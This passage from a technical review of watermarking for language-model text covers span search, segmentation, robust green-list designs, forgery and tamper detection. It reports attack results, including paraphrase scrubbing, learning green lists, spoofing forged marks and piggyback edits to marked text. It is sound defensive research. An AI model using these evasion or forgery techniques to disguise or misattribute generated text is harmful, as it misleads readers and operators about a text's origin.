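| | Whole document | Marked passage |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 600 | 150 |
| Green tokens expected by chance | 300 | 75 |
| Average green count | 344.6 | 119.6 |
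| Surplus | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| Standard deviation by chance | 12.2 | 6.1 |
| z-score | 3.6 | 7.3 |

The passage scores twice as high as the document, which is the √f loss for a marked share f of one quarter.

### What the search costs

Searching for the span with the highest z-score produces more false positives, because unmarked text can contain short runs of green tokens by chance. With γ = 0.25, six green tokens in a row have a z-score of 4.2, and about one in ten unmarked 600-token texts contains such a run. A WinMax detector, which uses the highest z-score of any span, would therefore flag at least 10% of these texts at the usual threshold of 4, while a single test of each whole text would flag about 3 in 100,000.

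Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the WinMax threshold from its scores on unmarked text. The right threshold depends on length, because longer texts have more spans to test, and on the kind of text, because a repeated phrase can create a cluster of green tokens. Calibrating a strict threshold also takes a lot of text, and their comparisons used only somewhat more than 500 unmarked samples.

A Bonferroni correction needs no samples. For the 180,300 spans of a 600-token text, it raises the threshold from 4 to about 6.3. WinMax would still detect about 90% of documents like the one in the example, while the whole-document score would detect about 35% at the uncorrected threshold of 4. The detector should use exact binomial p-values for the spans, or set a minimum span length, because the bell curve is a poor approximation for short spans. With γ = 0.25, a run of 14 green tokens scores 6.5 but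 is about 80 times as likely as the bell curve predicts.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary here because overlapping spans have similar scores. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) measured this effect in a detector that searches DNA sequences written by a model, and found that 16,136 windows were equivalent to about 840 independent tests. Correcting for 840 tests instead of 16,136 would lower the threshold by about half a standard deviation.

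When edits fall evenly across the text, searching for marked passages only makes detection harder. For a 200-token text, the Bonferroni-corrected threshold for the search is about 5.9. If an editor replaces 20% of the tokens at random and each green list depends on one preceding token, the average whole-text score is 5.4. That is well above the whole-text threshold of 4, but the corrected search would miss most such texts.

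Picking the best span after searching a document also distorts estimates of how much of that span came from the model. *Detecting Is Not Counting* (Chen, 2026) studies this with Aaronson's watermark by computing the minimum number of tokens in a passage that came from the generator. When Chen applied a formula that is valid only for a passage chosen in advance to the passage with the highest count, the minimum was too high in 56% of human-source documents for one model and 71% for another.

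The count from Chen's own method, CountScan, was too high in at most 0.2% of cases. CountScan raises the evidence threshold by the natural logarithm of the number of scored tokens to cover every passage at once. It then removes the strongest pieces of evidence one by one until the rest falls below the threshold, and the number removed is the guaranteed minimum. For passages of 128 to 512 tokens from OPT-1.3B, covering all passages lowered the count by only 11 to 13 tokens.

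A high-scoring span can also mislead a reader about who wrote the rest of the document. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (Shen, Huang and Wan, 2025) warns that a detector relying only on WinMax is easy to spoof, since one inserted marked segment is enough to produce a high score. Reporting the location of the span is therefore safer than calling the whole document machine-written.

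### Marked passages pasted into human writing

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested WinMax by pasting passages from their watermarked Llama model into human-written documents. Marked text made up 25% or 10% of each document, either in one piece or split into three. In a 1,000-token document with 10% marked text split into three pieces, each piece has only about 33 tokens.

At 25%, WinMax and the whole-document z-score performed about equally well. At 10%, WinMax was clearly better. The following averages, again calculated with the signal from the main KGW test, help explain the difference for 1,000-token documents:

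| Marked share | Pieces | Whole-document z | z of one piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| 25% | 3 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 3 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

A whole-document average of 4.7 already separates marked from unmarked documents almost perfectly, so a higher score for the passage can barely improve the AUC. When only 10% of the text is marked, the whole-document score is too low, and searching for the passage can help more. But splitting the passage hurts WinMax, while the whole-document score depends only on the total number of green tokens. With γ = 0.25, about half of all unmarked 1,000-token texts contain five green tokens in a row, which score 3.9, so a 33-token piece with an average score of 3.4 doesn't stand out.

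The paper gives conflicting results for the whole-document score when 25% of the text is marked. Its introduction reports an AUC above 0.95 for 150 marked tokens in a 600-token document, but its results section reports less than 0.85 for 600 tokens and less than 0.7 for 200. The higher figure is closer to the theoretical prediction of about 0.99 for 600 tokens. The lower figures are close to the predictions of 0.85 and 0.72 for documents with 10% marked text, so the results section may have described the wrong setting.

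When the marked share stayed the same, the watermark's AUC again rose steadily with length, up to 1,000 tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared the watermark with a retrieval system, which looks for similar text in a database of everything the model has written, and with RADAR, a trained classifier that doesn't use the watermark. Both performed poorly on longer documents when only 10% was marked, in retrieval's case because the added human text makes the document less similar to the stored original. Under the most severe conditions, only WinMax became reliable enough for the researchers' purposes.

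They also tried to use the order of the colours without choosing a span. In unmarked text, the lengths of green runs follow a geometric distribution, in which each extra green token multiplies the probability by γ. A pasted watermarked passage should add some unusually long runs, so they compared the observed run lengths with the expected ones using a chi-squared test, but this never performed better than the ordinary z-score.

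### Searching fewer windows

Testing only some spans can reduce the computing time and the correction for multiple tests. In *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2024) divide the text into blocks of 32 tokens, then separately into blocks of 64, 128 and so on. They call this set of blocks a geometric cover. Any marked passage that is long enough contains a complete block at least a quarter as long as the passage.

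A 600-token text has only 34 blocks, so the Bonferroni threshold is about 4.8 instead of 6.3. But block boundaries rarely match the passage. The 150-token passage in the example is sure to contain a complete 64-token block, but that block has an average z-score of only 4.8, compared with 7.3 for the whole passage. A larger block that covers most of the passage can score higher.

TextSeal uses windows that overlap by half, so a passage is less likely to fall across a boundary. Its detector works as follows:

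1. It slides windows of 50, 100, 200 and more tokens along the text, moving each by half its length. A 12,000-token document has about 960 windows.
2. It ranks the windows by their total score and computes p-values for the best ones.
3. It takes the window with the lowest p-value, masks its tokens and searches the rest, up to a default of five windows.
4. It compares three results: the whole text, the best single window, and several windows combined. It corrects the second for the number of windows and the third for the number of possible combinations.
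5. It takes the lowest of the three p-values and multiplies it by 3.

The last step keeps the method reliable when the marks are spread evenly and the whole-text score is best. Multiplying the p-value by 3 has the same effect as raising a z-score threshold from 4 to 4.25, so the detector loses little sensitivity on these documents.

Sander and colleagues placed 400 marked tokens in Wikipedia text. The whole-text test no longer reached a p-value of 0.01 in documents longer than about 4,000 tokens. The combined detector still gave p-values below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens, where 3.3% of the document was marked. In an 8,000-token document, it detected the watermark when they split the 400 tokens into two or three pieces, but it performed worse with five pieces of about 80 tokens each.

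The same dilution lowers a KGW score, although these results are not for green lists. At the signal strength measured in the main KGW test, a 12,000-token document containing a 400-token marked passage has an average whole-text z-score of 2.2, while the passage alone scores 11.9.

### Finding where a passage begins and ends

A search can show that a document contains marked text but place the boundaries badly. TextSeal locates the marked passages in a separate step. Once the corrected test has found a watermark, TextSeal drops the corrections and highlights tokens where a moving average of the scores is high. This recovers short fragments that the corrected test misses, but that test's error rate does not apply to each highlighted sentence.

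Zhao and colleagues use a similar idea for green lists, treating each token's colour as a noisy measurement of a local average, which is γ in unmarked text and higher in marked text. The Aligator algorithm estimates this average at each token, and the detector highlights every token where the estimate exceeds a threshold. To reduce errors at the ends of the text, they join the end to the beginning, run the algorithm from several random starting points and average the results.

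Across the watermarks tested, including KGW and one that uses a single fixed green list, the average overlap score was above 0.55. This score is the number of tokens that the true and predicted passages share, divided by the number that belong to either. For a 150-token passage, a prediction of the right length that starts about 43 tokens late would score 0.55. That is accurate enough to direct a reader to the right paragraphs, but not to decide who wrote a particular sentence.

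Statisticians have a longer tradition of looking for change points, the positions in a sequence where its distribution changes. In 2024, Li, Li and Zhang, in *Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, applied this approach to watermarks:

1. The detector takes a short window around each token and scores it with the real key and with many random keys. The p-value is essentially the share of random keys that score at least as high.
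2. In unmarked text, the p-values spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. In marked text, they cluster near 0. The detector finds the position where the p-values before and after it differ most.
3. To judge whether the difference could be chance, it repeatedly builds new sequences from blocks of neighbouring p-values. It keeps neighbours together because their windows overlap, which makes their p-values similar.
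4. It repeats the search in many intervals of different lengths. It accepts boundaries from the narrowest significant intervals first, as these are less likely to contain several boundaries.

In tests on 500-token texts with 20-token windows, the method separated marked from unmarked text better when there were one or two boundaries than when there were four. It also found some false boundaries in fully marked texts, in places where the watermark happened to be weak. Aaronson's watermark gave better results than the other sampling-based scheme tested.

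Li, Li and Zhang did not test green lists. At the signal strength of the main KGW test, a 20-token window has an average z-score of 2.7, and editing would lower it, so the p-values would be noisy. A wider window would reduce the noise but make the boundaries less precise. The follow-up, *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, improves the test for each window. Neither paper solves the case where a document combines text from several models with different watermarks.

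*Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) argues against treating the two ends of a passage as unrelated change points. Its algorithm, WISER, searches for whole intervals where the scores rise and then return to normal. Statisticians call this pattern an epidemic change because an outbreak also has a beginning and an end.

### The Pattern Stability Score

Paraphrasing may leave no passage fully intact but still damage a text unevenly, a pattern that WinMax reduces to a single number. Mansouri and colleagues developed a detector that summarises the whole pattern and also checks how it changes when another model paraphrases the text again:

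1. The detector uses the key to mark every token green or red.
2. It slides a 50-token window along the text in steps of 10. If the edge of a window would cut through a green run, it widens the window to include the run.
3. In each window, it computes the z-score, the length of the longest green run and the number of runs with that length.
4. It summarises each of these three measures across the windows by its mean, variance, minimum, maximum, skewness and kurtosis. The last two describe how lopsided and how heavy-tailed the values are. It also measures how similar the z-scores of nearby windows are, which gives 20 statistics in total.
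5. Another language model paraphrases the text one or more times, and the detector computes the local z-scores of each version. Their standard deviation at each window position is the Pattern Stability Score.
6. XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, uses all these numbers to estimate how likely the text is to be marked.

Mansouri and colleagues expected local scores to vary less between paraphrases when the text was marked. In their main test, Llama-3-8B wrote marked passages with γ = 0.25 and a fairly weak bias of δ = 1.5. The human passages came from PG-19, a collection of books. Mistral-7B-Instruct paraphrased both sets repeatedly. They trained the classifier on 70% of the passages and tested it on the rest. The table gives the results for 1,500-token texts after one and eight paraphrases:

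| Detector | AUC after 1 | AUC after 8 | Detected at 1% false positives, after 1 | Detected at 1% false positives, after 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text z-score | 0.742 | 0.668 | 42% | 24% |
| WinMax | 0.821 | 0.723 | not reported | not reported |
| The 20 window statistics | 0.881 | 0.786 | 65% | 43% |
| Window statistics and stability | 0.961 | 0.912 | 84% | 64% |

The AUC comparison exaggerates the improvement. The whole-text baseline is a yes-or-no verdict at z = 4, which treats a score of 3.9 the same as a score of 0. If scores were normally distributed, a detector that finds 42% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate would have an AUC above 0.9, not 0.742. The WinMax baseline also uses a fixed-width window instead of trying every span. The detection rates at 1% are a fairer comparison and still show a large gain. However, if the test set contained 300 human passages (30%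 of 1,000), a 1% rate means only about three false positives.

When Mansouri and colleagues gave the classifier 20 local z-scores in order, it did worse than the whole-text score on passages that Qwen2-7B had paraphrased once, with an AUC of 0.589 against 0.733, so position alone did not produce the gain. The surviving evidence was probably in different places in different texts, so a rule about particular positions did not work from one text to another. Summary statistics avoid this problem. In the main test, adding the stability scores raised the AUC by another 0.08 after one paraphrase and 0.13 after eight.

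The detector transferred fairly well to new material. A classifier trained on Llama-3-8B text from the PG-19 test that Mistral had paraphrased one to three times had an AUC between 0.878 and 0.926 when the generator, the paraphraser and the type of text all changed. Text paraphrased by Gemma-7B was harder to detect. Even with a classifier trained on Gemma-7B's output, the AUC fell from 0.835 after one paraphrase to 0.729 after seven. For manual edits to 20% of a text, Mansouri and colleagues report an AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.627 for the whole-text score.

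Paraphrasing the text again makes detection much slower. The window statistics take 0.8 to 3.2 seconds, while the whole-text z-score takes less than 0.1 seconds. One additional paraphrase brings the total to 20–35 seconds, and seven bring it to 2–4 minutes. The first additional paraphrase seems to provide much of the benefit, since the result for text already paraphrased eight times used only one more.

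An operator also needs marked and unmarked texts to train the classifier. The classifier's output is not a p-value, so the operator can't use the formula that links a z-score to a false positive rate and has to measure the error rate on human writing instead. The human passages in these tests had gone through the same paraphrasing as the marked ones, which makes them an imperfect substitute for essays that people wrote and edited themselves. Mansouri and colleagues tested only long English prose, excluded code and highly technical writing, and did not establish whether one threshold works across different kinds of text. Performance dropped considerably at 300 tokens after seven or more paraphrases, because short texts have few separate windows to compare.

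## Choosing green lists that survive edits better

Even with better weights and searches, a detector can use only the evidence left in the edited text. When changing one token also changes whether nearby tokens count as green, some of that evidence is lost before the detector runs. The operator can prevent this only by choosing a different rule for the green lists when generating the text. Some rules ignore the context, some base the list on a single preceding token, and some base it on the meaning of the text. All of them have drawbacks, and a watermark that survives more edits also survives edits that make the text false.

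### One fixed list

*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) proposed Unigram, a version of KGW with one fixed green list (h = 0), so an edit can change the colour of the edited token but not of any other.

Their robustness theorem measures editing by edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. If a marked text of n tokens has a score of z, then after η edits (with η below n) the score is at least

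z − max{ (1 + γ/2)η/√n, (1 − γ/2)η/√(n − η) }

With γ = 0.5, the first term is the larger one until the edits reach 64% of the text's length. The argument is short:

1. With a fixed list, one edit removes at most one green token and changes the length by at most one.
2. After η edits, the green count has therefore fallen by at most η, and the length has changed by at most η.
3. Putting the worst combination of these changes into the z-score formula gives the bound.

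In KGW with h = 1, a colour belongs to a pair of neighbouring tokens. Replacing or deleting one token breaks two pairs and can remove two green tokens, so the 1 in the first term becomes a 2. This is why Zhao and colleagues call Unigram twice as robust, though with γ = 0.5 the ratio of the two bounds is 2.25/1.25, or 1.8. For a context of h tokens, the factor is (h + 1) + γ/2.

The published bound on how much each edit can lower z is too optimistic because it omits the z-score's factor of 1/√(γ(1 − γ)). For 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, the bound is 0.09 per edit, but replacing a green token with a red one lowers z by 0.14. Including the factor doubles the bound to 0.18. The bound for KGW omits the same factor, so the comparison between the two schemes still holds.

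With the corrected bounds, a 200-token text with a z-score of 8.4, the average in the main KGW test, stays above 4 after any 24 edits under a fixed list and after any 13 under h = 1, even if the editor knows every token's colour. Random edits lower the score much less, but by the (1 − r)^(h+1) rule, light random editing still lowers it about twice as much under KGW with h = 1 as under a fixed list.

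Zhao and colleagues compared the two schemes on 200-token texts from LLaMA-7B, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. Both detectors found every unedited text. The table shows the share of paraphrased texts they found, at a false positive rate of 1%. BART is a summarising model, and the two Dipper rows differ in how freely Dipper rewrote the text.

| Paraphraser | KGW, Wikipedia text | Unigram, Wikipedia text | KGW, long answers | Unigram, long answers |
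|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.5% | 86.6% | 32.7% | 44.2% |
| Dipper, less varied | 38.6% | 72.9% | 37.2% | 63.9% |
| Dipper, more varied | 49.0% | 77.7% | 43.2% | 69.3% |
| BART | 34.2% | 59.0% | 45.7% | 65.6% |

The advantage was smaller in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-4B and scored the first 300 tokens. After paraphrasing by Dipper, Unigram's detector found 90–98% of the texts and KGW's found 78–86%. The texts were longer, and some of the Dipper settings changed only the order of the content, so paraphrasing weakened KGW's detection less.

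### What a fixed list gives up

A fixed green list is easier for an outsider to learn than one that changes with the context, because the same words are favored throughout the marked text. The outsider can look for words that appear more often there than in ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues tried this with 700,000 tokens from 2,500 queries to LLaMA-13B. Their estimated lists were better than guesswork but unreliable.

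They also simulated an editor who had the complete list and used a thesaurus program to replace green words. The AUC fell to 0.84, while the perplexity of the text rose from 45 to 193. The rise in perplexity is limited reassurance, because a current language model could probably find replacements that fit much better. Zhao and colleagues suggest changing the list from time to time. The detector would then have to test a text against every list used, and correcting for 20 lists raises a z-score threshold of 4 to about 4.7.

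Repeated words are a more immediate problem because they affect honest writers. Under a fixed list, every repeated word distorts the score in the way that only repeated phrases do with a wider context. If token i appears cᵢ times in a text of n tokens, the variance of z over different keys is close to

V = (1/n) Σ cᵢ²

The ordinary z-score assumes a variance of 1, which is correct only if no token repeats. Suppose a 200-token text uses its eight most common tokens 12, 10, 8, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 4 times, another 20 tokens twice each, and the rest once. The variance V is then about 3.1, and the standard deviation is 1.75. Roughly one key in 90 would put this unwatermarked text above a threshold of 4, compared with one in 30,000 if the variance were 1.

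Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on false positives that depends on V and on how many times the most common token appears. These are the right quantities, but the limit's constants are too large for setting a threshold. For a 200-token text with no repetition, guaranteeing a 1% false positive rate would require a threshold of about 45, while the highest possible score is 14. In their experiments, they used a threshold of 6, saw no false positives and still detected 94–100% of the watermarked texts.

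They also propose a detector that counts each distinct token only once. In tests on 6,200 unmarked texts with several keys, its false positive rate matched the theory. Ignoring repeats leaves less evidence, and detection of text that two larger LLaMA models wrote and ChatGPT paraphrased fell by about 1.5 to 10 percentage points. Counting each token once also doesn't protect an operator against an unlucky key.

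### Letting one of several tokens decide

In SelfHash, only the context token with the smallest hash sets the seed, so replacing one of h context tokens changes the seed with probability 2/(h + 1), which is only 2/5 for four tokens. The probability is higher than 1/h because the new token can have the smallest hash even if the old one didn't. Counting both the old token and the new one, there are h + 1 tokens, each equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the seed changes if the smallest hash belongs to the old token or the new one.

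A replaced token belongs to the context of the next h positions, but it changes the green list at an average of only 2h/(h + 1) of them. That is fewer than two for any h, whereas an ordinary hash changes the list at all h positions. In theory, a wide context should therefore make the watermark only slightly less resistant to edits. After an editor replaces 30% of the tokens at random, the average score would be about 3.2 with h = 32, slightly below the 3.5 calculated earlier for h = 4.

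*Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* tested several rules on news text that Dipper had paraphrased at two settings. The "sum" rule adds up the hashes, so changing any context token changes the list. The table shows the share of texts detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Rule | Context width | Dipper, milder setting | Dipper, stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|
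| LeftHash | 1 | 80.3% | 24.7% |
| Minimum | 3 | 92.1% | 28.7% |
| Minimum | 4 | 82.6% | 25.4% |
| Minimum | 6 | 71.0% | 14.4% |
| Sum | 4 | 29.5% | 1.0% |

With four tokens of context, the minimum rule held up about as well as LeftHash with one token, and far better than the sum rule with four. But wider contexts reduce detection more than the calculation suggests. In another test in the same paper, where ChatGPT paraphrased the text, the minimum rule's detection rate fell from 73.5% with h = 4 to 49.5% with h = 8 and 32.4% with h = 32, compared with 91.8% for a fixed list.

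Unlike random replacement, paraphrasing also adds, drops and moves words. In a wide context, a token with a very small hash sets the seed for a long run of positions. If an edit removes that token, the detector uses the wrong green lists for the whole run. This probably makes scores vary more from text to text, so more texts fall below the threshold.

One way to protect the seed is to give the hash function very few possible outputs. With only 16 values, several tokens in a context often share the smallest one, and the seed stays the same if any of them survives the edit. This raised detection after ChatGPT's paraphrases from 49.5% to 78.9% for h = 8, and from 32.4% to 53.4% for h = 32. However, 16 values allow only 16 different green lists, and the text became noticeably less varied.

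The paper's own scheme, SEEK, avoids much of that repetition by splitting the vocabulary into d parts and colouring each part separately:

1. The software hashes every context token to a number from 1 to d.
2. If at least one context token has the number i, part i of the vocabulary gets one division into green and red. If none does, it gets a default division.
3. The green parts together form the green list for that position.

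An edit changes part i only if it removes the last context token numbered i or introduces the first one. The default setting has six context tokens and d = 6, which gives up to 64 green lists. With these values, about 98% of contexts contain at least two tokens with the same number. SEEK's detector found 96.0% of the news texts after paraphrasing with Dipper's milder setting and 36.8% after the stronger one. Both rates are higher than those of any rule in the table.

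### Lists that follow the meaning

A paraphrase changes words but should leave the meaning mostly intact, so a list that depends on meaning should change less than one that depends on exact tokens. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models*, built a scheme called SIR on this idea. It works as follows for each new token:

1. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, reads all the text generated so far.
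2. A small neural network converts these numbers into a value close to +1 or −1 for every token in the vocabulary. These correspond to green and red.
3. The software multiplies the values by δ and adds them to the logits.

Liu and colleagues trained the small network to produce similar colourings for similar meanings and different colourings for unrelated ones. They also trained it to colour each token green about as often as red across texts, which makes the colours harder to learn from word frequencies. The detector repeats the first two steps and checks whether the average value is clearly above zero.

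The table compares SIR with KGW at three context widths on 200-token texts from LLaMA-7B. The texts were generated by random sampling, and detection was measured at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Text | KGW, h = 0 | KGW, h = 1 | KGW, h = 3 | SIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3.5 | 59.0% | 53.5% | 22.5% | 74.0% |
| Dipper, new wording | 71.5% | 45.0% | 22.0% | 76.5% |
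| Dipper, new wording and order | 76.5% | 47.0% | 15.0% | 87.5% |

SIR did better than every version of KGW here, including the fixed list, but with beam search the fixed list did better than SIR on all three kinds of paraphrase. Against word replacement, SIR was about as robust as a fixed list when the synonyms suited their context, but only as robust as KGW with h = 1 when a program picked them from a dictionary without checking the fit. SIR therefore helps most when an edit preserves the meaning.

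The 2026 comparison by Feng and colleagues was less favourable to SIR. They tested four combinations of model and text. After paraphrasing, SIR was 12 percentage points ahead of KGW in one combination, about level in two and 5 points behind in the fourth. After translation into French and back, it trailed KGW in three of the four, by up to 21 points.

SIR also needs the embedding model for both generation and detection. On LLaMA-7B, this raised the time to generate 200 tokens from 5.8 to 7.2 seconds, although running the two models in parallel removed nearly all of the delay. A more serious drawback is that SIR has no known false positive rate, because its colours come from a trained network instead of the random number generator that KGW uses. Liu and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the null hypothesis holds for text unlike the training material.

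### Marking phrases instead of tokens

*Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum, 2026) applies the watermark to stretches of text instead of single tokens. Its scheme, SwordStamp, builds on SemStamp, in which an embedding model assigns each sentence to one of eight regions by meaning. Two of the eight regions are valid at any time and serve as the green list. The generator drafts sentences until one lands in a valid region, and the detector counts the valid sentences and computes a z-score.

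In SemStamp, the region of the previous sentence determines which regions are valid for the next one. Moving, splitting or joining sentences therefore causes the same kind of damage as changing a context token in KGW. SwordStamp makes three changes:

- The same regions are valid throughout, so the order of the sentences no longer affects the count.
- The unit is a phrase of at most 15 words. The software cuts long sentences where the meaning shifts most, so the cuts depend less on punctuation.
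- The generator drafts 64 candidates and keeps the one deepest inside a valid region, so a rewording has to shift the meaning further to move it out.

Diaa and colleagues tested news passages of up to 256 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a paraphrase as successful if it escaped detection at a 5% false positive rate and kept at least 90% of the content, as rated by another model. Dipper succeeded on 39.7% of SemStamp passages and 6.5% of SwordStamp passages. For the versions that form regions by clustering, the rate fell from 30.3% to 4.5%. Keeping the valid regions fixed, the same change that turns KGW into Unigram, accounted for about 27 of the 33 percentage points of improvement in the first comparison.

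The success rates were 18.7% for SwordStamp and 10.8% for the clustered version against the most effective rewriting method that Diaa and colleagues tried without access to the key. They did not test KGW, so these rates do not show how much better SwordStamp does than KGW.

SwordStamp takes a lot of computation because it drafts more than 100 candidates per finished sentence, compared with between 5 and 9 for the two SemStamp versions. Quality ratings also fell by about 2 to 4 points out of 100. Another problem is similar to Unigram's trouble with repeated words. Most of the phrases in an unmarked article on a single topic may fall in a few regions, and if those regions are valid, the article scores high. To keep false positives at 1%, Diaa and colleagues had to set the threshold at about 3.6 instead of the 2.33 that the bell curve would give.

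### Removal against forgery

Someone who learns enough of the green lists can write new text that passes as the model's own. A forged watermark could make the model's operator appear responsible for harmful text. A narrow context makes the lists easier to learn, so the settings that protect against removal tend to make forgery easier.

*Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* tested both paraphrasing and forgery. Its forger had 30,000 marked responses and used a statistical method that Jovanović, Staab and Vechev introduced in 2024. The table shows the share of marked news texts detected after ChatGPT paraphrased them, at a false positive rate of 1%, and the share of forged texts that the detector accepted as marked, at a stricter rate of 0.1%. The forged texts were responses to general prompts or prompts for fake news.

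| Rule | Context width | Detected after paraphrase | Forgeries accepted, general | Forgeries accepted, fake news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeftHash | 1 | 72.8% | 83% | 91% |
| Minimum | 3 | 83.3% | 98% | 100% |
| Minimum | 4 | 73.5% | 85% | 95% |
| Minimum | 6 | 52.9% | 13% | 31% |
| Sum | 4 | 13.9% | 17% | 25% |
| SEEK | 6 | 80.5% | 10% | 18% |

Widening the minimum rule's context from four to six tokens cut accepted forgeries from 85% to 13% on general prompts, but the detector then missed almost half of the paraphrased texts. Factors other than context width also matter, since LeftHash was harder to forge than the minimum rule with three tokens. The paper's explanation is that texts marked with SelfHash have higher z-scores, so the forger learns more from them.

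SEEK did well on both measures, which suggests that an operator can reduce the trade-off. But the forgery method was designed for ordinary contexts, and one adapted to SEEK's small number of lists might succeed more often. Even in these tests, the detector accepted nearly a fifth of the fake news forgeries.

### When false text carries a genuine mark

An attacker can sometimes exploit an existing mark instead of forging one. Suppose a marked 200-token text contains the sentence "The committee approved a modest budget for the library", and someone changes "approved" to "rejected". This lowers the z-score by at most 0.14 with a fixed list and at most 0.28 with h = 1. A text that scored 8.4 still passes easily, so the detector flags it as the model's output even though it now contains a statement the model never made. This attack is called piggyback spoofing, and it requires no knowledge of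 the key.

Feng and colleagues designed a scheme called Cocktail to reveal such changes. It puts two marks with separate keys into every token. The durable mark depends on one preceding token and the candidate itself, so an edit damages it only locally. The fragile mark depends on everything written so far, so changing one word changes the list at every later position.

Adding two KGW biases would distort the text twice, so Cocktail uses the reweighting method of SynthID-Text. It adjusts the probabilities in 30 rounds, each with its own green list covering about half of the vocabulary. In each round, the new probability of a token is

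p′ = p × (1 + g − q)

where g is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and q is the total probability of the green tokens. Averaged over keys, each token keeps its original probability. The operator decides how many rounds go to each mark.

The detector computes one z-score for each mark. If both scores exceed their thresholds, it reports the text as intact. If only the durable score does, it reports tampering. If the durable score is below its threshold, it reports no watermark. The durable score is necessary because a low fragile score could also come from text that never had a mark.

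The table shows results for news text from Llama-3.2-1B. The first two columns give the share of edited texts that each detector still attributed to the model. The other columns give the share of altered texts flagged as altered when 1% of intact texts were also flagged. In one test, another model reversed the sentiment of the text by changing a limited number of words. In the other, a program replaced 5% or 10% of the tokens. For schemes with a single mark, an unusually low z-score was treated as the sign of alteration.

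| Scheme | Paraphrased | Translated and back | Reversed sentiment flagged | Replaced tokens flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, h = 1 | 86.0% | 76.4% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Unigram | 98.2% | 78.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| SIR | 87.4% | 70.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cocktail, equal rounds | 82.0% | 93.2% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Cocktail, four durable rounds to one fragile | 92.4% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 89.5% |

A single z-score is almost useless for detecting small changes, because scores vary far more between marked texts than a few edits change the score of any one text. Cocktail flagged at least 89.5% of altered texts in every setting. Giving more rounds to the durable mark improved attribution after paraphrasing but made tampering somewhat harder to detect.

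The fragile mark has to depend on a long stretch of text for this to work. When Feng and colleagues limited it to the previous 40 characters, the detector flagged only 7% of altered texts, compared with 88% for 200 characters. They also standardise the text before hashing it, so extra spaces and look-alike characters do not count as tampering.

The fragile score also depends on where the text is edited. An edit halfway through leaves about half of the score, and an edit in the last sentence leaves nearly all of it, so the detector can miss a false closing statement. Feng and colleagues suggest scoring the end of the text separately but have not tested this.

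A tampering verdict also doesn't show whether the meaning changed, because correcting a spelling mistake in the first line disturbs the fragile mark as much as reversing a claim there. An editor who improves a marked draft will usually trigger the verdict. It is most useful where people expect the model's exact words, as in a published chatbot answer. A reader who sees it should ask for the original before attributing any sentence to the model.
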